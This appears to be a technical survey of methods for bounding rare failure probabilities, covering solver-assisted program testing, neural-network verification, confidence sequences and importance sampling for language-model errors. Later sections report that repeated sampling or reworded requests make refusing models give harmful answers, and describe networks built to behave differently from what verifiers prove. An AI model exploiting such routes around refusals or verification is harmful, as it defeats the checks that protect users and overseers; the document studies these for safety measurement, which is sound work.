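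More worryingly, Auffray and colleagues found that about 5% of the scores in the plain runs lay more than three predicted standard deviations from the predicted value, instead of the expected 0.27%. If the errors are normal, the true standard deviation is about 1.5 times the predicted one. An input that seems to be seven standard deviations from failure, with a failure probability of about 10⁻¹², is then only 4.6 away, with a failure probability of about two in a million. Errors of that size would make c/β far too large for the bound to be useful.

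The fit was worst for the release condition that Auffray and colleagues expected to be safest, with large errors among the low, more dangerous scores. The model's average collision probability for this condition was zero to within numerical precision, so the procedure classified it as totally safe without a second stage. If a check reveals such errors, they suggest increasing the model's variance by hand, which amounts to choosing a less informative prior.

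## Program failures bounded region by region

If the system under test is an ordinary computer program, the tester can read its code. A solver can prove that whole regions of inputs are safe, so the tester does not have to assume monotonicity or trust a fitted model. No hidden failure cell can lie in a proved region, and the limit on black-box testing applies only to the remaining inputs. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) present DISE, a tool that divides the inputs into regions, bounds the failure rate in each by proof or by random tests, and adds up the bounds, weighted by each region's probability.

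### How DISE chooses regions

Ray and Thakkar's example is a safety monitor that reads an integer x, with small values much more common than large ones. If x is below 50, the program always behaves safely. Otherwise it evaluates a complicated condition, and a fault occurs if the condition holds. DISE handles such a program in four steps:

1. Start with a single region that contains all inputs. Run the program on a few random inputs and record which branches each run takes.
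2. Split the region along a condition that these runs encountered, such as x < 50.
3. Use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, to check whether any input in the new region could take a different path. If none can, and the path always has the same outcome, the region's failure rate is exactly 0 or 1.
4. If the solver can't settle a region, test random inputs from it or split it again. DISE chooses the action with the largest expected reduction in error per unit of cost.

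In the example, one solver call shows that the fault affects no input below 50. Those inputs make up 99.43% of normal use, so the fault can affect at most 0.57%. DISE then draws all further tests from the remaining inputs, where plain Monte Carlo would place only about one run in 175.

Let wᵢ be the probability of region i, rᵢ the observed failure rate there and hᵢ the statistical margin. The upper bound on the failure probability μ is the sum of

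- wᵢ for each region that the solver has proved to fail,
- wᵢ(rᵢ + hᵢ) for each region with test results but no proof,
- wᵢ for each region with neither, since all of its inputs might fail,
- β, a limit on the total error in the region probabilities.

### Where the region probabilities come from

DISE assumes that the inputs are independent integers with known distributions. If each condition involves only one input, the region is a box, and its probability is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. For a region of any other shape, DISE adds up the probabilities of its points. Both methods are exact, so β is zero.

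Adding up points is impractical when there are too many. *MCPA* (2019) describes the usual alternative for equally likely inputs, which is to turn each program path into a formula and count the inputs that satisfy it. Exact counting is often intractable too, so Ray and Thakkar also allow approximate counters with a certified error.

DISE falls back on importance sampling for a region such as x + y < 1,000 when the input space is too large for exact calculation. This takes no runs of the program, because the formula is enough to check whether a point belongs to the region, but the certificate again needs a limit on the weights. DISE never used this fallback in Ray and Thakkar's experiments, because every input space was small enough for exact calculation.

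### Sharing out the error probability

The regional bounds must all hold at once, so DISE fixes a maximum number of regions, K, before the run and gives each region an error probability of δ/K. If the region probabilities are estimates, the tester first divides δ between the region probabilities and the failure rates, then divides each part by K.

With δ = 1% and K = 1,000, this replaces ln(1/δ) = 4.6 with ln(K/δ) = 11.5 in each region's bound. Ray and Thakkar describe the effect of such corrections as a small factor, but adding up the bounds can loosen the result much more. Suppose ten equally likely regions each receive a tenth of n tests, and no test fails. At 99% confidence, each region's bound is ln(1,000)/(n/10), or about 69/n, and the weighted average of the bounds is the same. Pooling the same tests would give a bound of 4.6/n, fifteen times lower.

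Dividing the inputs therefore helps only if the solver can settle some regions or the tester can concentrate on a few important ones. After the solver finishes, the tester can avoid most of the loss by merging all the unsettled regions, drawing fresh tests from the merged region, and computing a single bound.

### Stopping when the bound looks good

DISE decides how many tests to run in a region from earlier results, which invalidates an ordinary bound. Suppose μ is exactly one in a million, and a tester wants a 99% bound just below that. If the planned 4.6 million plain runs include a failure, the tester continues to 6.6 million, and so on. Each bound alone has a 1% chance of being wrong. With four chances to stop, at zero, one, two and three failures, the probability of certifying a false bound is about 2.4%. A tester who kept testing indefinitely would be certain to certify a false bound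 eventually.

A confidence sequence removes this problem. An ordinary upper bound Uₙ satisfies

P(Uₙ ≥ μ) ≥ 1 − δ, for each n

while a confidence sequence satisfies

P(Uₙ ≥ μ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the only change is moving "for every n" inside the probability. All the bounds in the sequence now hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, so the tester can stop at any time and for any reason.

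A simple way to construct such a sequence is to divide δ among the possible stopping times. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does this for every sample size, using shares that sum to at most δ. With shares of δ/(n(n + 1)), for example, the logarithm at a million tests rises from 4.6 to about 32. It rises less when fewer stopping times are allowed. In the last column below, the first stopping time gets half of δ, the second gets a quarter, and so on.

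| Failures so far | Runs for an ordinary 99% bound of one in a million | Runs if the tester may stop at any row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 million | 5.3 million |
| 1 | 6.6 million | 8.2 million |
| 2 | 8.4 million | 11.0 million |
| 3 | 10.0 million | 13.7 million |

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed tighter confidence sequences that shrink steadily as data arrive. DISE uses one based on the betting game of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. If the game is fair, the probability that the bettor's capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so the tester can check the capital after every run.

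Every quantity that the tester monitors while sampling needs a time-uniform bound. This includes a region's probability if the tester keeps drawing importance samples until the estimate seems to settle. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers confidence sequences that need weaker assumptions about the data, but they are only approximately valid, like the normal interval at a fixed n.

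### Benchmarks and interval widths

One test was to decide whether the probability of a load of at least 5,000, which was 0.00668, lay above or below a given threshold. DISE needed about 520 runs however close the threshold was to the true value. Plain Monte Carlo could not decide within 200,000 runs once the threshold was within 0.0005 of that value. The test is a very favourable case for proof, because a single comparison determines the outcome and the probability follows directly from the input distribution.

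In another test, DISE needed roughly the same number of runs to reach a half-width of 0.005 for all event probabilities between 0.0005 and 0.002. That half-width is 2.5 to 10 times the probability, so reaching it did not require a tight upper bound. For events more common than about 1%, plain Monte Carlo needed fewer runs than DISE.

The largest comparison used programs from SV-COMP, a software verification competition. Ray and Thakkar kept 126 of 601 programs after removing those that DISE could not handle and those that had no variable input, crashed, or ran too long. The competition does not specify how often each input occurs, so they assumed a distribution that favours small integers between 0 and 99. The standard budget was 2,000 runs at 95% confidence.

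| Method | Median half-width | Programs with an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing only | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Proof only | 0.043 | 51 |
| DISE | 0.0030 | 59 |

DISE gave a narrower interval than proof alone on 50 programs, an equal one on 71 and a wider one on five. It gave a narrower interval than random testing on 64 programs and a wider one on 62, but its median interval was six times as wide as random testing's. Separate margins for each region probably explain part of this.

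However, the random-testing figure is hard to reconcile with the stated budget. After 2,000 runs without a failure, no valid 95% upper bound can be below 0.0015, so the half-width should be at least 0.00075. Either these experiments used more runs or the intervals are too narrow to be certificates. Ray and Thakkar computed the intervals with the Wilson formula, which reaches its stated coverage only on average over possible values of μ.

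### How many tests a proof saves

Suppose a proof shows that every input is safe except those in a region R with nominal probability π. Let μ_R be the failure probability of an input drawn from R. Then

μ = π · μ_R

The tester draws n inputs from the nominal distribution restricted to R. If none fails, the exact binomial bound on μ_R is about ln(1/δ)/n, so

U = π ln(1/δ)/n

If π is one in a thousand, a 99% upper bound of one in ten million takes about 46,000 runs without a failure, compared with 46 million for plain Monte Carlo. If some runs fail, the tester multiplies the exact binomial upper bound for that number of failures by π. If π is below the target bound, no tests are needed.

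R is an outer set with a weight ceiling of π, as in the method of Auffray and colleagues, but here a proof guarantees that R contains every failure. In the two-sided Gaussian example, suppose a proof rules out failures for all inputs between −3 and 3. The remaining inputs have a total probability of 0.0027, and about 7% of them fail. With 10,000 runs sampled from these remaining inputs, the 99% upper bound is typically 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with a true μ of 1.91 × 10⁻⁴.

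Ray and Thakkar make the same calculation for a limit of one in a billion at 95% confidence. Reaching that limit takes three billion plain runs, but 3,000 runs are enough if the unproved part has a probability of one in a million. They did not test these calculated savings experimentally.

### How much of a neural network's input space can be verified

Proofs for neural networks usually leave more of the input space undecided. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into boxes and try to prove each one entirely safe or entirely unsafe. They use random samples to place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then repeatedly divide the undecided box with the highest probability.

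The method was tested on nine networks from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, with normally distributed inputs. The property concerned one output of the network, not a whole flight. The method took at most about six and a half minutes per network and left 1.5% to 7.6% of the probability undecided. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, it left 8% to 65% undecided.

Li, Chen and colleagues do not sample the undecided part to tighten the bound. Doing so would reduce the number of tests by a factor of about 65 for the best ACAS Xu network and 13 for the worst, but only 1.5 for the hardest rocket-lander case. The full probability of any boxes already proved unsafe would have to be added to the bound.

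A proof about a complete control system must also account for the effects of each decision over time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a car that uses camera images to stop before an obstacle. An image-generating neural network replaced the camera. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they searched for a failing run and, if they found none, tried to prove that every start in the cell is safe.

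| System | Proved safe | Proved unsafe or failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, most complete result | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| ACAS Xu, least complete result | 92.4% | 0.01% | 7.6% |
| Braking, greyscale images | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Braking, colour images | 47% | 35% | 18% |

The ACAS Xu rows give shares of probability, while the braking rows give shares of cells. A cell with a failing run may also contain many safe starts, so a tester would need to sample it too. If all starting states were equally likely, the part without a safety proof would have a probability of 35% for greyscale images and 53% for colour. Testing only that part would cut the number of runs by a factor of about three for greyscale and two for colour. The saving could be much larger if drivers seldom start braking from the distances and speeds in that part.

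The greyscale proofs took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all of them on cells that an earlier method had left undecided. Almost none of the undecided colour cells had been analysed yet.

The verifier can fail completely on larger systems. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the same three researchers certified six of eight benchmark problems in which the required property holds. One of the two they could not certify was a quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state. Dietrich and colleagues used sampling to handle a quadrotor with the same number of dimensions.

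Another way to combine the two methods is to sample first and then prove a property of each sample. *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* introduced this approach for software in which some inputs have a known distribution and others only a known range. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) draws random starting states and, for each, checks all the images that a model of the camera could produce. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of drawing a starting state that the verifier can't prove safe. This bound can't fall below the share of states that the verifier leaves undecided, even if none of them fails.

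A developer can also guard the unproved region while the system runs. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot controller with a runtime shield. In regions without a proof, the shield replaces unsafe actions with certified alternatives.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong proofs

The bound π ln(1/δ)/n requires the true π or an upper bound on it. If π is one in a thousand and a tester estimates it from 1,000 draws, there is a 37% chance that no draw lands in R. The estimate would then be zero, and the formula would give a bound of zero.

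The tester can fix this by splitting δ between two upper bounds, one on π and one on the failure rate inside R, and multiplying them. With a million draws, about 1,000 fall in R, and the 99.5% upper bound on π is about 0.00108. With 46,000 safe runs inside R, the combined 99% bound is about 1.25 in ten million instead of one in ten million. The extra draws take little computation because the tester only checks whether each one lies in R, without running the system.

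An incorrect nominal distribution makes π wrong too. If real users reach R ten times as often as the assumed distribution predicts, the bound is too low by a factor of ten, even if the proportions inside R are right.

An error in the proof is worse. If the region believed safe contains failures with a total probability of one in 100,000, then μ is at least 100 times the certified bound of one in ten million, and no number of tests inside R will reveal it. The error probability δ covers only unlucky draws, not a faulty verifier.

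*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, using 26 networks trained with 206 planted violations that standard search methods could not find. The paper also describes a case from the 2023 neural-network verification competition in which one tool reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark, but the results were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

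The competition's scoring cannot detect every error of this kind. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, but the organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a claim of safety stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

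A verifier's error invalidates an upper bound only if it marks an unsafe region as safe. A false alarm leaves a safe region unproved, which requires extra tests but does not make the bound too low. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that 3% of verdicts from general software verifiers on neural-network code were wrong. One tool, CBMC, gave 121 wrong verdicts on 912 problems, all of them false alarms.

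A correct proof may not hold for the program that actually runs. Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its results. In standard double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can equal 0 or 1, depending on the order of the operations and the rounding rule. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a particular computing environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. DISE's solver similarly treats inputs as mathematical integers, so DISE leaves a region open if the program uses bit-level operations there.

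Running the deployed system on inputs from the proved region is a useful check for large errors. But a tester who does not trust the proof at all still needs about 46 million runs to rule out a hidden failure probability of one in ten million at 99% confidence.

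## Rare errors of language models

Verifiers that cannot reach a conclusion about a 12-dimensional quadrotor can prove little about a language model with billions of parameters, so researchers use sampling to estimate how often such a model fails. In 2026, several groups applied importance sampling and related methods and reported failure probabilities of one in a billion or less, but none of their importance-sampling results is a certified upper bound.

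A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a thousand good answers and then a bad one. A failure probability can describe variation between prompts, between answers to one prompt, or both.

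### Arithmetic problems with interchangeable parts

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rates of three small or inexpensive models on school arithmetic. It turns nine word problems into templates with variable names and numbers. In Template 0, for example, the model must find the combined length of the remoras attached to a fish as a percentage of the fish's length. This template has five parameters and 90,000 versions, all equally likely under the nominal distribution. The model answers each version several times, and fails the test if the majority answer is wrong or there is a tie. A formula supplies the correct answer, so no human or model has to judge the responses.

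The errors cluster strongly on particular parameter values. In three model-template combinations, a single value accounted for more than four-fifths of the errors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often went wrong when a recipe's ratio included one cup of water, because it converted cups into teaspoons without being asked. The model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, repeatedly miscalculated two-sevenths of 84, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite miscalculated 35 × 43. Voting makes the clustering stronger because it removes random slips but not errors that a model makes every time. On the template with 35 × 43, Gemini's error rate fell from 0.87% with four answers per vote to 0.095% with sixteen.

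Kim and colleagues fit a proposal to these clusters with the cross-entropy method, using ten rounds of 500 to 100,000 tests each, and then mix in the nominal distribution with a weight of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. At an error rate of 0.0254%, ten rounds of 500 tests (5,000 in total) have a 28% chance of finding no errors, which leaves the proposal uniform.

The table gives results for a nominal share of 0.1 and sixteen answers per vote. The saving is the number of plain Monte Carlo tests divided by the number of importance-sampling tests needed for an interval of the same width.

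| Model and template | Estimated error rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, template 4 | 2.59% | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss, template 0 | 0.0254% | 3.8 |
| Gemini, template 0 | 0.0328% | 5.3 |
| Qwen, template 0 | 0.0614% | 16 |
| Gemini, template 6 | 0.0953% | 156 |

The saving ranged from a factor of 0.95, a slight loss, to 156 across all models, templates and settings. The largest saving came from the template with 35 × 43. That pair appears in only one in 540 versions, so a proposal that concentrates on it can make failures hundreds of times as common. Gemini's errors on template 4 were more frequent and more spread out, and importance sampling saved nothing there.

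Even with the saving in tests, a million votes of sixteen answers each take 16 million answers. Template 0 has only 90,000 versions, so a tester could instead run one vote on each version, using less than a tenth as many answers. If the model either always or never fails on any given version, this gives the exact error rate. Importance sampling becomes more useful when there are too many versions to test them all.

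### What the reported intervals guarantee

The reported 99% intervals use the normal approximation, so their coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of many tests. Kim and colleagues therefore checked the coverage by drawing 100 sets of tests for each setting and counting how many intervals contained a reference value from a billion simulated plain tests. They report savings only for settings where at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained that value.

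A hundred repetitions are too few to distinguish 99% coverage from somewhat lower values. A setting with a true coverage of 95%, which has five times the nominal error rate, passes about 12% of the time, and one with 97% passes about 42% of the time. Even a perfect score shows only that coverage is above about 97%, at 95% confidence. Reporting only the settings that pass adds a selection effect. If a tester tries 20 settings whose true coverage is 95%, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%.

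The check is still useful evidence. An interval like the one from N(4,1) in the two-sided Gaussian example, which misses most of μ, would fail it every time. But the check needs the brute-force reference that importance sampling is meant to replace, so for a new model without a reference, a tester has to assume that the method works as well as it did on these three models.

The reference was also computed from stored answers rather than fresh ones. Kim and colleagues saved 16 to 40 answers to every version and simulated each vote by drawing from them with replacement. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to one problem 10% of the time. In a vote of sixteen fresh answers, at least eight are wrong about once in 16,000 votes. If the votes are drawn from sixteen stored answers, the failure rate averages about one in 240, some 70 times higher, because the stored set can by chance contain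 four or five wrong answers. Overestimating the failure rate is safe for an upper bound, but it complicates comparisons between models. Qwen had only 16 stored answers per version, compared with 32 for Gemini and 40 for gpt-oss, so part of its higher error rate on template 0 may come from the resampling.

### Reusing the tests that shaped the proposal

Kim and colleagues count the tests needed for importance sampling as the number of fitting tests or the number of estimation tests, whichever is larger. They reason that the fitting tests can be reused in the estimate, so a tester who has run 100,000 fitting tests and wants a million tests in total would need only 900,000 more.

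Reused tests are not independent of the later ones. If the first round finds errors at one parameter value and none at another, every later round concentrates on the first value. One unlucky round then affects hundreds of thousands of tests, but the usual formulas assume the tests are independent. Maurer and Pontil's inequality requires independent results, so it does not apply to this design.

The tester must also weight each reused test from round t by p/qₜ, where qₜ is the proposal that produced it. For example, if the final proposal makes failing inputs 100 times as likely as the uniform proposal of the first round, using the final proposal to weight first-round tests makes each failure count for 0.01 instead of 1. The estimate from that round then averages μ/100 instead of μ.

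The simplest fix is sample splitting. The tester uses one set of tests to choose the proposal, discards it, and computes the bound from fresh tests. Given the chosen proposal, the fresh tests are independent, so every finite-sample bound for a fixed proposal applies. The total number of tests becomes the sum of the numbers needed for the two steps instead of the larger of them, so it at most doubles. The 156-fold reduction in tests would still be at least 78-fold, but a reduction of less than twofold could disappear.

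A tester who wants to keep the fitting tests can use a martingale bound. With the right weights,

E[wᵢfᵢ | all earlier tests] = μ

for every test i, because each proposal is already fixed when its tests are drawn. The accumulated error is then a martingale, a running total whose expected next change is always zero. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which is about testing causal explanations of how neural networks work, uses this property to prove a Hoeffding-type bound for adaptively chosen samples. For an upper bound at a fixed n, the margin is the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent tests. With a weight ceiling of 10 and a million tests, it is 0.015 at 99% confidence, about 60 times the estimated error rate of gpt-oss on template 0. The betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas is much tighter for rare failures and relies on the same property, since a bet is fair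 if its next result has the right mean given the past.

In both cases the weight ceiling has to hold in every round. Kim and colleagues mix in the nominal distribution only after the fitting, so the ceiling of 10 doesn't cover the fitting tests. Their updates provide a weaker ceiling because each round keeps 90% of every parameter value's previous probability. After nine updates, a value has at least 39% of its original probability. With five parameters, the joint probability can fall to 0.9% of its original value, which allows weights of up to about 115. A tester could avoid this by mixing in the nominal distribution from the first round.

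*Asymptotic optimality of adaptive importance sampling* (Delyon and Portier, 2018) proves that an adaptive estimate eventually behaves as if the tester had known the best proposal from the start, however the tests are divided between rounds. This supports reusing the tests that fitted the proposal in the estimate when the sample is very large, but it gives no bound for a particular sample size n.

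### A finite-sample bound for the same error rates

Suppose the tester splits the sample and draws a million fresh tests with a nominal share of 0.1, so that W is 10. At 99% confidence, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is

7 · 10 · ln(200)/(3 · 999,999) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

This is about half the smallest of the three error rates on template 0 and twelve times the failure probability that a 99.999% reliability target allows. The table adds the other terms, using the standard errors implied by the reported intervals. The last column gives the typical exact binomial bound from a million plain tests.

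| Template 0, all values × 10⁻⁴ | Estimate | Upper end of reported interval | Certified bound, importance sampling | Certified bound, plain tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen | 6.1 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

Plain testing gives a lower certified bound than importance sampling for all three models, even for Gemini on template 6, where the saving was 156. A million tests give a certified bound of about 1.09 × 10⁻³ with importance sampling and 1.03 × 10⁻³ with plain testing. The savings came from a narrower normal interval, which has no term for the weight ceiling. With ten million tests, that term in the certified bound would be a tenth as large, and importance sampling would give a slightly lower bound on template 6.

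A larger nominal share lowers the certified bound. Kim and colleagues found that their results changed little between shares of 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.5, the last term falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the bound for gpt-oss falls to about 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, nearly as low as with plain tests.

Certifying 99.999% reliability this way would be inefficient. At a nominal share of 0.1, the last term alone requires more than 12 million tests, and even the best possible betting bound needs 4.6 million. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 460,000 tests without a failure.

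Where a model made no errors on a template, Kim and colleagues report an exact binomial upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, which would meet the target. However, they calculated it by treating a million votes drawn from the stored answers as independent tests of the model. For Gemini, there are 32 stored answers to each of about 100,000 versions, enough for only about 200,000 separate votes of sixteen answers each. If none of those votes fails, the limit at the same confidence level is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which misses the target.

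### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on a later attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

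To estimate these probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues sample from a proposal model, a version of the original shifted towards harmful answers. Each model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the importance weight is a product of ratios, one per token, as in a simulation with many time steps. If the proposal makes ten tokens in a harmful answer half as likely as the original does and leaves the other token probabilities unchanged, the answer's weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A proposal can therefore produce many harmful answers even when the ones that the original model is most likely to give have very large weights.

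Angell and colleagues limit the mismatch by mixing the original model's probabilities into the proposal at every token. This limits the weights less than an ordinary defensive mixture does. If the original model's share is one-half, each token's probability ratio is at most 2, but the weight of a 50-token answer can be as high as 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. The tester could instead choose between the two models once per answer, as an ordinary mixture does. With the same share, the weight would then be at most 2 for an answer of any length. This limit makes a certificate possible but not a tight one, because with 1,000 answers the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.025 at 99% confidence.

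These estimates come without a certificate, so the evidence for their accuracy is a comparison with brute-force sampling. On most requests, estimates from 1,000 answers drawn from the proposal agreed with those from 10,000 answers drawn by plain sampling, and Angell and colleagues estimate a 10- to 20-fold saving. They also tested sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

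The comparison becomes weak for probabilities near one in 10,000. If exactly one of 10,000 plain answers is harmful, the 95% exact interval runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so two estimates that differ by a factor of 200 can both fall inside it. Angell and colleagues leave out requests with no harmful plain answers, which removes 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and biases the remaining brute-force estimates upwards. A request with a true probability of 3 in 100,000 has a 26% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it stays, its brute-force estimate is at least three times too high.

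Some of the published estimates are far too low to check by brute force, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. Such a value may be correct, or the proposal may have produced only harmful answers that are very unlikely under the original model and missed the more likely ones, as N(4,1) does in the two-sided example. Finding no harmful answers in 10,000 brute-force samples doesn't distinguish these cases, because the 99% upper bound is still 4.6 × 10⁻⁴.

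The judge also introduces error. If it wrongly labels one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, the measured probability cannot fall much below one in 1,000, however good the sampling is. A bound for one prompt also may not hold for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19 with the most harmful wording.

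### Checking probabilities of one in a billion

Brute force is too expensive to provide a reference for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this by choosing events whose probability they can calculate another way. Most of their 319 events are the appearance of a particular token v somewhere in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. For each continuation y from the original model, they compute

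Σ p(v | tokens before position l)

over all positions l before v has appeared. Each term is the chance that v appears next for the first time, so the sum has the event's probability as its mean. Every continuation contributes a positive amount even if v never appears. For the rarest events, the resulting references have relative errors of about 1%.

The estimates use only whether v appeared, which is all they could use for a more complicated failure. The proposal is again a model shifted towards the event, either GPT-2 Small or the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Yang and colleagues draw fresh continuations for the final estimate, so the sample is split.

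They measure accuracy by the number of factors of ten between an estimate and the reference, and report the 95th percentile of this number over repeated estimates. Mean squared error, which is more common, can give a better score to an estimator that misses the event. For a probability of 10⁻⁹ and 128 continuations, an estimator that always returns zero has a relative squared error of 1, while plain Monte Carlo has a relative squared error of about eight million.

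With 128 continuations per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude across 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, so for a typical event about 95% of estimates are within a factor of 15 of the true value. For 50-token continuations and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, importance sampling needed about 1,100 continuations to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for plain Monte Carlo. These counts exclude the 38,400 continuations used to fit each proposal. Counting all computation, the median reduction for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ was still about 5,700-fold.

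The method worked less well when three tokens had to appear in any order, because the proposal has to cover every order. For these events, the largest reduction in the number of continuations was 196-fold, or 11-fold when fitting the proposal is included.

A tester might multiply an estimate by 15 and treat the result as a 95% upper limit. This would usually work for events like the ones tested, but it is not guaranteed to work for an event such as an AI agent deleting a database. Yang and colleagues note that neither the observed weights nor the effective sample size can certify coverage of paths to the event that never appeared in the sample. With 128 continuations, certifying an upper bound of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would require proof that the weight is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for every continuation in which the event occurs.

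### Methods without a shifted model

Other groups avoid products of token ratios by sampling in a different way. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, ask how often a model responds to a random prompt with at least 20,000 tokens or with extreme repetition. They turn random points from a normal distribution into short synthetic prompts and use multilevel splitting. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the length thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000 tokens. The first three steps each kept a tenth of the samples and the last about a third, so the estimate is

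0.1³ × 0.335 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁴

from 3,700 responses. In four other configurations, the average of five runs fell inside the 95% exact interval from plain Monte Carlo. Eshra and colleagues make no claim of accuracy for much rarer events. The estimates also depend on the artificial prompts. Building the prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some results by up to two orders of magnitude, so they don't show how often real users would see such responses.

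*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain that, for a fixed prompt, repeatedly cuts a story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The paper applies this method to unusually hard-to-read text from a tiny model trained on children's stories. Some estimates in the tails changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran twice as long, and Dorman and colleagues caution against treating their intervals as having known coverage. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, it found none of those with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

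Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model. They periodically shift sampling toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, so they don't need to train a proposal distribution. Such a method would presumably have difficulty finding answers that look harmless until their last few tokens.

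### Estimates, checked estimates and certified bounds

An estimate counts as checked here if an independent reference was precise enough to reveal a large error.

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, error rates on templates | Checked against stored answers |
| Angell and colleagues, probabilities of about 10⁻³ or more | Checked |
| Angell and colleagues, probabilities far below 10⁻⁴ | Estimates |
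| Yang and colleagues, token events down to 10⁻⁹ | Checked |
| Eshra and colleagues, four configurations with plain tests | Checked |
| Eshra and colleagues, frontier models | Estimates |
| Dorman and colleagues, far tails | Estimates |

The certified bounds these experiments support come from the plain samples collected as references. If one of Angell and colleagues' models gave no answer that the judge called harmful in 10,000 attempts at a request, the probability of such an answer is at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, at 99% confidence. For the bounds on all 313 requests to hold together at that confidence, the tester has to divide the 1% error probability by 313, which raises the limit for each such request to about 1.0 × 10⁻³.
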